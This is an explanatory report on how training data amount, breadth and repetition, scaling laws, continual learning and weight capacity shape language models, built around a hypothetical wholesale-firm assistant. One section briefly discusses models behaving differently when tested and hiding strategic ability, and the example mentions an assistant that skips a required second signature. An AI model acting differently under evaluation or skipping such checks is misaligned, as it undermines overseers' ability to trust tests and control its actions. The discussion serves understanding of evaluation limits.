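# Training Data Breadth, Continual Learning and the Capabilities of AI Models

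## What a language model learns from data, and when it stops learning

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities come mostly from data. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjust it further, and release it. Most models stop learning after release, so their internal numbers stay the same however many people use them. This raises two questions. The first is how the amount and range of training data shape what a model knows and can do. The second is whether a model could keep learning after release, as people do at work, and what makes this difficult. Research on the second question is called continual learning.

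Suppose a wholesale firm starts using an AI assistant to handle invoices, refunds and supplier queries. The firm's procedures are not on the public web. Some are in a manual, some exist only in the habits of the staff, and a few change every quarter. A competent new employee would know most of them after six months. For the assistant to do the same, what it learns in those months has to be stored somewhere, and there are few places to store it.

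### How training sets the weights

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, the weights start out as random numbers, and training consists of changing them.

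In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model processes a passage and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really did come next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

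$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where T is the number of tokens in the passage and w_t is the token at position t. This is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Take the sentence "Refunds over 500 dollars need a second signature". If the model gave "signature" a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of one in twenty it adds about 3.0. The program works out, for every weight, which small change would have lowered the loss, makes all the changes at once and moves on to more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and runs over billions or trillions of examples.

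The formula contains no terms for facts, grammar or arithmetic. A model learns these because they help with prediction. It stores them all in the same weights, so training on new material can sharply reduce performance on old material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The score may come from human preferences between two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

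After that, the developers build the model into a product and deploy it with its weights fixed. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The system can change from day to day while the model stays the same. Developers also revise the model from time to time, often by more fine-tuning, so learning only pauses between versions. But they have no particular reason to include the wholesale firm's refund rules in the next version.

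There are good reasons to freeze a model's weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update their own weights, gives certification as one. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, these documents no longer describe the model in use. Transformer adds a simpler concern, that malicious users could easily steer a model toward harmful behavior if it updated on every piece of user feedback.

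### Amount, breadth and repetition

"More data" can refer to amount, breadth or repetition. Amount is the total number of tokens the model processes in training. Breadth is the number of distinct subjects, tasks and wordings in those tokens. Repetition is how often the same material appears, whether because the collection contains duplicates or because the developers train on it several times.

The amount of training data and its breadth can vary independently. Suppose the firm's manual is 200,000 tokens long, and the firm wants to fine-tune its assistant on a million tokens. It could train on the manual five times. It could have someone write out each procedure in five different ways, which broadens the wording but adds no procedures. Or it could add the manuals of four other wholesalers, which widens the range of subjects but leaves the firm's own rules as a fifth of the total. All three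 plans use a million tokens, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same assistant. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests part of this contrast by teaching models new facts through either varied examples or strict repetition.

In pretraining, the amount, breadth and repetition of data are harder to separate. Developers who double their collection of web pages usually get more tokens, more subjects and more duplicates. The *International AI Safety Report* describes curation, the cleaning of data before training, as a stage in which teams remove duplicates and try to cover different topics better. Both steps change breadth and repetition, and removing duplicates also makes the collection smaller. A finding that models improve with "more data" therefore doesn't show which of the three caused the improvement, unless the researchers held the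 other two constant.

### Knowledge, capability and disposition

The terms for what training produces are similarly confused. Here, knowledge means only the facts that a model can answer questions about, capability means the tasks it can carry out, and disposition means what it tends to do when it has several options.

In the firm, the assistant has the knowledge if it can answer that refunds over 500 dollars need a second signature. It has the capability if it can process a refund in the accounts software from start to finish, even when the original invoice is missing. Its disposition shows in what it does when a customer is impatient, the second signatory is at lunch, and the software would let the payment through anyway. An assistant might know the rule but use the software badly, or it might have both the knowledge and the capability and still skip the signature.

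Knowledge, capability and disposition correspond only partly to pretraining, fine-tuning and the human feedback at the end of training. Chen and colleagues do describe the final stage, which they call alignment, as bringing a model's outputs into line with human preferences and values. But developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks in the later stages to improve a model's capability in mathematics and programming, and fine-tuning can add facts as well.

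The distinction matters because a test records only behaviour. If the assistant pays a refund without the second signature, it may not have known the rule, it may have failed to find the right field in the software, or it may have known the rule and found the field but paid anyway. The firm would want to fix each of these problems differently. A pass is ambiguous too, since good behaviour during a test might come from a disposition that holds only during tests.

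### Continual learning and its two routes

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge or skills over time while keeping the old. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a post for newcomers to the field, gives two conditions that distinguish it from related ideas: the data change over time, and the learner usually cannot freely revisit earlier data. If the firm saved six months of material and trained on all of it together with the original data, that would be joint training, the standard continual learning tries to match. Teaching the assistant about refunds without caring whether it could still write a polite letter would be transfer learning.

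In the traditional formulation of continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks, and the aim is to keep the total loss over all of them low even though the earlier data are no longer fully available. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning in Transition* that this formulation rests on three seldom-stated assumptions: learning happens before deployment, the weights hold what the model has learned, and updates come from training on data that someone has supplied. Recent work has relaxed all three assumptions.

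*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) goes further and defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. This definition covers cases where the assistant should discard something it learned, which the older emphasis on forgetting handled badly. In month two, the assistant might have to learn a new subject, such as customs forms, and keep everything else. In month four, the firm might lower its refund limit from 500 dollars to 300, and the assistant would have to stop using the old limit to get refunds right.

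The paper's notation is general enough to cover any method. After stage k the learner is

$$\theta_k = \mathcal{U}_k(\theta_{k-1}, \mathcal{D}_k)$$

where θ is the state of the learner, D_k is the new material, and U_k is any update at all. It may change the weights, edit the instructions, write to an outside memory, or do nothing. To score the result, one tests the assistant on every month's procedures after every month. Write R(i, j) for its accuracy on month j's procedures once it has been through month i. Over six months, the measure called backward transfer is then

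$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(R_{6,k} - R_{k,k}\bigr)$$

If the assistant scored 80% on invoices at the end of January and 60% on the same invoices at the end of June, January contributes minus 20 points to the average. A negative average means later training lowered scores on earlier tasks, on average. A companion measure, forward transfer, shows whether the earlier months helped with procedures the assistant had not yet encountered.

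The firm can update the model by training it further, which changes the weights, or it can leave the weights alone and put new material in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. The second method works because models can often do a new task from examples or notes in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. When the notes exceed it, the system can keep them in a separate store, search that store for each request, and add whatever looks relevant to the prompt. The "memory" of a chat product generally works this way. Transformer compares it to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on himself.

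*Learning on the Job* (2026) studies a set-up very like the wholesale firm's. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who wrote it, work for a company that sells memory systems of this kind. Their agent serves simulated bank customers and has to find the rules by searching roughly 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent gets feedback on whether it was right or wrong. If it failed, the feedback may also include the correct sequence of actions. The agent then writes a short rule for later use, and its weights don't change.

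Storing information in weights and storing it in context have nearly opposite drawbacks. Training takes effort up front, but a lesson in the weights then takes up no space in the prompt, whereas notes take up space every time the system uses them. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) similarly notes that summaries carried over from earlier sessions compete for a limited context window. On the other hand, as *Panini* (2026) points out, someone can check, correct or delete individual records in an outside store. The firm can find and delete the old refund limit in its notes, but it cannot reliably do the same in the weights. Weights and outside stores also behave differently when they are overfull. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an overfull store drops some records or fails to retrieve them, but the others stay intact. New training on overfull weights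 overwrites earlier content, which is harder to reverse.

Whether supplying information through the prompt counts as learning is partly a matter of definition. Transformer uses "learning" only for changes to the weights, while *Panini* counts in-context learning as a form of continual learning. The firm would not care where the refund rule is stored as long as the assistant applies it, but the difference might matter a good deal if some kinds of skill turn out to be impossible to write down as notes.

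### Three claims, and what would test them

It is widely accepted that training on broader data gives a model broader abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states almost in passing that general-purpose systems can do many tasks because developers train them on large, diverse datasets. This explanation combines two separate properties, the amount of data and its breadth. Curves fitted to the loss of many models show how prediction improves with the amount of data. Measurements of how many facts a model can store put a limit on how much it can retain, however much data it is trained on. But only controlled experiments that vary breadth while keeping the amount of data fixed can isolate the effect of breadth, and researchers can rarely afford to run them on the largest models.

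A second claim is that models are held back because they don't learn after deployment. The podcaster Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, calls this a "huge huge problem". He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, whereas a model loses its grasp of his preferences when the session ends. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and expecting the next to play well from written notes on what went wrong. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that companies train skills such as using a web browser or Excel into models before release, and asks why they would bother if a humanlike learner were close. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, expect continued scaling of existing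 systems to close the gap.

Four kinds of evidence bear on this. Experiments that teach a model one thing after another show how much it forgets, and comparisons of methods show how much of that forgetting is avoidable. Deployed systems show whether these results hold with real users. Comparisons with people are also needed because "held back" implies a standard, and Patel's is an employee after six months.

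The last claim is more of a worry, namely that a model that has learned so much may have strategic ability that tests miss. Strategic ability here means the ability to plan over many steps toward a goal while allowing for what others know and will do. The training text is full of negotiations, wars, frauds and office politics, and tracking what each person knows and wants helps a model predict such text. So a model might have picked up some strategic skill without anyone intending to teach it. Tests could miss this skill because testers didn't prompt the model in the right way, which is a failure of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. They could also miss it because the model behaves differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected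 as a result.

Researchers can look for such a gap by comparing a model's answers with what they can read from its internal states, or by fine-tuning the model to see whether a little training brings out an ability that prompting did not. These two kinds of evidence don't support equally broad conclusions. A fact that is in the weights but never appears in the answers is hidden knowledge, which is little evidence of a hidden capacity for planning. For example, if the assistant has the firm's discount table in its weights but fails to quote it, researchers learn very little about whether it could outmanoeuvre a supplier.

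## Fitted curves of prediction error against the amount of data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. To make one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. They want to predict the result of a training run before paying for it, since developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once.

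### The 2022 curve and its correction

The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, many amounts could follow "the refund came to". The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

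The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With β at 0.28, doubling the text cuts the third term by about 18%, and halving that term takes roughly twelve times as much text. More data therefore keeps reducing the error, but each further reduction of the same size takes much more data than the last.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade parameters against text. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as the older Gopher,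 which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on a large range of tasks.

This result led to the rule that a model should have about 20 training tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule only minimizes training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run.

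The rule has held up better than the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published chart and refitted the same formula. The new fit gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

The first fit was inaccurate partly because the paper had rounded its exponents and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both how the team trained Chinchilla and the paper's two other estimation methods. The refit implies about 20. Even so, the standard error on B is more than half of B's value, so the individual constants are less reliable than the overall shape of the curve.

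### How much data unlimited parameters would save

Larger models reach a given loss with less text, so it is natural to ask how far this could go. Suppose a developer has split a fixed budget in the best way. Since compute is proportional to N times D, 1% more text means about 1% fewer parameters. The extra text lowers the loss by about 1% of βB/D^β, and the lost parameters raise it by about 1% of αA/N^α. At the best split these two changes cancel, because otherwise the developer could still gain by shifting the budget:

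$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the total loss above the floor E is

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term vanishes, so the data term can be as large as both terms were before, and the model needs only a smaller amount of text, D′:

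$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The factor is about 8.5 with the 2022 exponents and about 7.1 with the refitted ones. It does not depend on the budget or the constants A, B and E. Moving each refitted exponent up or down by one standard error gives a factor between about 6.4 and 8.

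Under the refit, Chinchilla's prediction error is the floor of 1.817 plus about 0.082 from the parameter term and 0.075 from the data term. A model with unlimited parameters would have no parameter term, so it could reach the same error with a data term of 0.157, which requires about 188 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. This 7.4-fold reduction is slightly larger than the 7.1-fold reduction at the fitted optimum because Chinchilla is not exactly at that optimum.

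In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel responds to the suggestion that bigger models will eventually learn from as little data as people do. Citing the 2022 constants, he estimates that bigger models would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 10, but he puts the gap between models and people at thousands to millions of times. The factor of 10 is a little high, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

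This limit may be wrong, because it extends a curve fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters to infinity and assumes that the parameter and data terms add. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two terms interact. On one large collection of training runs, its prediction error was roughly half that of the additive formula within the fitted range and about two thirds lower for larger models, although the two formulas did about equally well far outside the range. If the terms do interact, the saving would have to be recalculated.

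Second, extra parameters can hurt when text is scarce, although the formula implies that they never do. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of increasing size on the same 200 million tokens with a standard recipe, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The larger model was overfitting, meaning it had fitted the details of its training text so closely that it predicted new text less well. Getting near the limit would therefore take a different way of training as well as a larger model.

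### When the text runs short

Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples each year. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, cite a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that training datasets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. Such dates are uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues had earlier estimated that high-quality English text would run out by 2024.

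The simplest response is to train for more than one epoch, or full pass over the training data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated passes help. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass over 178 billion. The model trained on repeated data finished with a loss only 0.5% higher.

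To describe the decline after that, they replaced D in the 2022 formula with an effective amount of data:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes then count as 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and sixteen passes as about 10.5. Repeated passes can never count as more than 16 times the unique text. The wholesale firm plans to train five times on its manual of 200,000 tokens, which by this formula would count as about 900,000 tokens of new text instead of a million. However, the formula was fitted to pretraining and may not hold for fine-tuning.

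The weakness of this formula is that repeating data can never raise the predicted loss. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that the loss eventually rises, and left most of the runs where this happened out of their fit. Several papers from 2026 include this effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) models repeated tokens as lowering the loss but also adding an overfitting penalty, and each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, traces the problem to the 2022 formula, which treats the number of examples a model has processed and the number of different examples available as the same quantity.

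Chai and Xiong (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. For every model they trained on repeated text, they also trained models of the same size on a single pass of fresh text. This let them estimate how much fresh text would have given the same loss, and from that the value of a repeated token, where 1 means as useful as a fresh token and 0 means useless. Tokens in a second pass had values between 0.87 and 1.02. The value fell in later passes, and about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than one pass over the same text would have given.

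How quickly repeated text loses its value depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes, and at 300 tokens per parameter after about ten. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew along with the model, the best number of passes barely changed. This helps to explain why earlier studies, which held different things constant, disagreed about whether repetition is worse for larger models.

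Chai and Xiong also compared runs with the same model size, unique text and number of repeats. Going over one portion of the text many times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out. More predictable text also lost its value faster when repeated. So even average loss depends on which text a model repeats and in what order, and neither the 2022 formula nor a simple count of passes accounts for that.

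Better training methods can also get more out of a small collection of text. Kim and colleagues asked how well one could do with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They first increased weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training and so discourages a model from fitting the details of its training text. They found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and that with this change larger models again did better than smaller ones. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling.

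The standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much data to match their best single model and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models. If the fitted curves hold for unlimited model sizes and unlimited ensembles, these factors rise to 2.29 and 5.17. The 5.17 figure is the most quoted and the least certain, because it extrapolates from another extrapolation.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the researchers kept 83% of the benefit by training one small model on text the ensemble had produced. The methods also worked when the researchers trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens.

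Baron and colleagues continued this work in the autumn of 2026. They showed that an earlier recipe, which kept settings such as weight decay fixed at every scale, got the loss on 100 million tokens down to 3.35 at best, after which more compute raised it. When they adjusted the settings to the size of each run and added ensembles, the loss was 3.27 with the same compute and under 3.20 with ten times as much, and it was still falling.

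These results make a shortage of text look less limiting than it did in 2022, but the experiments were very small. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times more than the 200 million in the main experiments by Kim and colleagues. They also tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the data savings would persist beyond that. Nobody has published a test close to the scale at which the shortage would matter.

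Another option is to add a different kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into English training data and found that this could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested only on ordinary language tasks. This is weak evidence that breadth can make up for a shortage of data, although code may just be unusually useful.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

Most published curves come from models far smaller than the ones people use. OpenAI published a rare exception on November 22, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onward.

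Perplexity is the loss in another form. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as in the formula for pretraining, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean it predicted every token with certainty. Log-perplexity, which OpenAI reports, is the loss.

OpenAI measures prediction error, or loss, on code from its internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, equivalent to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5, assuming natural logarithms. Pachocki writes that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began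 to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further unfamiliar abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

All these values for OpenAI's models are well below the floor of 1.8 in the refitted 2022 curve. They can't be compared directly with that floor, because a loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. Code is more repetitive than most prose, so its loss tends to be lower.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he hasn't named a first limit or a date.

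The first difficulty would be comparing companies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft could report this score only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Other developers would probably have to report the loss per byte of text and agree on what to test.

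A more basic problem is that the score can miss large gains in ability. Mowshowitz notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from models that reason step by step. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of the progress in those three years.

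The post also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor, on this data. The floor is hard to estimate, as the two fits to the 2022 experiments show. Their floors differ by about 0.12, which is more than Chinchilla's entire remaining data term. A model with a loss of 0.7 on OpenAI's code could improve by only about 0.1 if the floor is near 0.6, but by about 0.4 if it is near 0.3.

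The series is weaker evidence about the effect of data than the small experiments, because its models differ in size, design, compute and training text, and the post doesn't give the amount of text for any of them. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. More code in the training data would also lower a score measured on code, whether or not the model improved at anything else.

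### What an average over all text leaves out

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over every token in the test text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how wholesalers handle refunds, and that a model's loss on these tokens falls from 3.0, which is a bad guess, to 0.1, which is an almost perfect prediction. Its average loss falls by only 0.00003. Chai and Xiong treat differences below 0.002 bits per byte as too small to measure, so a model could gain or lose a whole area of knowledge without a visible change in the curve.

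The same averaging makes it hard to predict abilities from loss. Lower loss tends to go with better results. Kim and colleagues found that their models that predicted text better also made fewer errors on three standard benchmarks. But even Pachocki, who makes the strongest case for the measure, writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. His thresholds describe what OpenAI found after training each model, and he says he can't name the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70.

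The curves also don't separate the amount of data from its breadth, since a larger D usually brings more of both. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text alone and on code alone, and in both cases the best balance between parameters and text was close to the original one. Training on code alone can therefore produce much the same kind of curve as training on a broad sample of the web, even though the resulting models would be good at very different things.

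Repeated passes come closest to separating the amount of data from its breadth, since they add tokens without adding new text. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes over a quarter of the text were almost as good as one pass over all of it. The smaller collection was a sample of the larger one, so it probably covered the same common subjects and grammar, which account for most of the average error. The missing text could still matter, because the model could not learn a fact that appeared only there, however many passes it made.

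## Measurements of how many facts a model can store

A model has a fixed number of weights, so it can hold only a limited number of facts. Average loss doesn't show this limit, so researchers measure it directly by training a model on invented facts and working out how many it has kept. Because the facts are invented, the researchers know exactly how much information they contain, and the model can't have learned them anywhere else.

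### Counting bits with invented people

Storage is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among D equally likely values contains log₂ D bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated up to 20 million fictional people, chose a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun for each at random, and turned these into short biographies in English. Each university was chosen from 300, so it contains 8.2 bits. Each birth date was chosen from 67,200, so it contains 16 bits. The facts about each person total 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

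After training, the researchers check how much probability the model gives to the right values. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 in 300 is guessing and has stored nothing. If it gives a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored 7.2 of the 8.2 bits. For a whole person,

$$\text{bits stored} = 47.6 - \frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

where ℓ is the model's loss summed over the tokens that state the facts. Tokens that only fill out the sentence, such as "She completed her education with a focus on", don't count. Allen-Zhu and Li add a similar term for the names, sum over all the people and divide by the number of parameters.

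An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, whatever the wording. The number of exposures differs from the number of passes over the data, since one pass over the web might include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and only one to the founding year of a village. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the models tested stored about 2 bits per parameter at best, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

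The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the 2-bit figure barely depended on their depth or width. Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits did not change the figure, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. One tested design used under 9% of its weights at a time, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much.

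At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. How many facts that amounts to depends on the size of each fact. The five facts about each invented person, not counting the pronoun, average 9.3 bits each, so the model could store about 1.5 billion facts of that size, or half as many if each fact appeared only 100 times in training. The same space would hold 14 billion yes-or-no facts but only about 420 million random ten-digit account numbers. These figures exclude the space needed to store the names the facts belong to.

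Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This estimate is much less certain than the 2-bit figure. They count about 20.5 billion words in these sources and assume, without measuring, that each word contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on strings of random tokens instead of biographies. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The researchers then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the model's predictions, and counted the bits saved as memorized. As they added more strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

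The 3.6-bit figure is higher than the 2-bit figure partly because the task is simpler. Random strings have no grammar or meaning, so the model can use all its capacity to store them, and it only has to continue each one in its original order. A model trained on biographies also uses capacity to learn how English sentences express a birthplace or an employer, which the count of facts doesn't include. It must also connect each value to the right name when the order and wording of the sentences change. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore closer to a measure of raw storage, and the 2-bit figure is the better guide to how many facts a model can hold.

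Both numbers depend on the experimental setup. Morris and colleagues got an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. In a related experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models trained to memorize random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. All such figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might fit more into the same weights.

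Even at the highest of these figures, a model can store only a tiny fraction of its pretraining text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of training text. Such a model therefore has to rely on patterns that apply to many passages. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less as they began to predict new text better.

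### The size needed for Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mostly from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. It also grew as training repeated the facts, up to about 1,000 passes.

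They repeated the experiment with Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimated from the fitted line that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorize all of it in 100 passes. This count excludes the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

The Wikidata estimate works out to about 67 parameters per fact, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's result for 100 exposures implies about 9 for facts like theirs. Part of the gap may come from the Wikidata study's stricter test, which gives no partial credit for a nearly certain answer, and part from how much information each real fact contains. The largest model in that study had only half a billion parameters, so the estimate is a rough order of magnitude.

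Lu and colleagues also found that models often stored two facts separately even when one followed from the other. Learning to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given the representative was as hard as learning two unrelated sets of facts. For the wholesale firm, this would mean that a model stores "Account 4417 belongs to Harris" and "Harris has account 4417" separately.

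Later work suggests that better training can avoid some of this waste. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could memorize a set of invented facts perfectly. They gave each model up to 40,000 exposures and tuned many more training settings than earlier studies had. With this tuning, facts that implied each other needed smaller models than unrelated facts did. This advantage disappeared when they tuned only two settings.

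Their main result sounds like a challenge to the earlier measurements. They varied a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, and found that the smallest sufficient width d for N facts was

$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

For large sets of facts, each extra unit of width lets a model store about 44% more. Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than previously estimated.

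However, they gave every entity in their facts its own token, so the embedding table grew with the data. At the largest size, 49,920 facts, it held 99% of the parameters. When they counted every parameter, their models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest sets, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the embedding table much smaller. The width needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96, so the facts took up similar amounts of space whether the table was large or small.

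If the wholesale firm's procedures, prices and customer records came to 50,000 facts of 10 bits each, 250,000 parameters could hold them, a negligible part of a model with billions. Getting the model to learn them is harder, because it needs to see each fact many times and a manual may state a rule only once or twice. Lu and colleagues' models memorized almost nothing accurately with fewer than 35 passes. Those were small models trained from scratch. A large pretrained model may need fewer passes, but one would probably not be enough.

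### Why models miss rare facts

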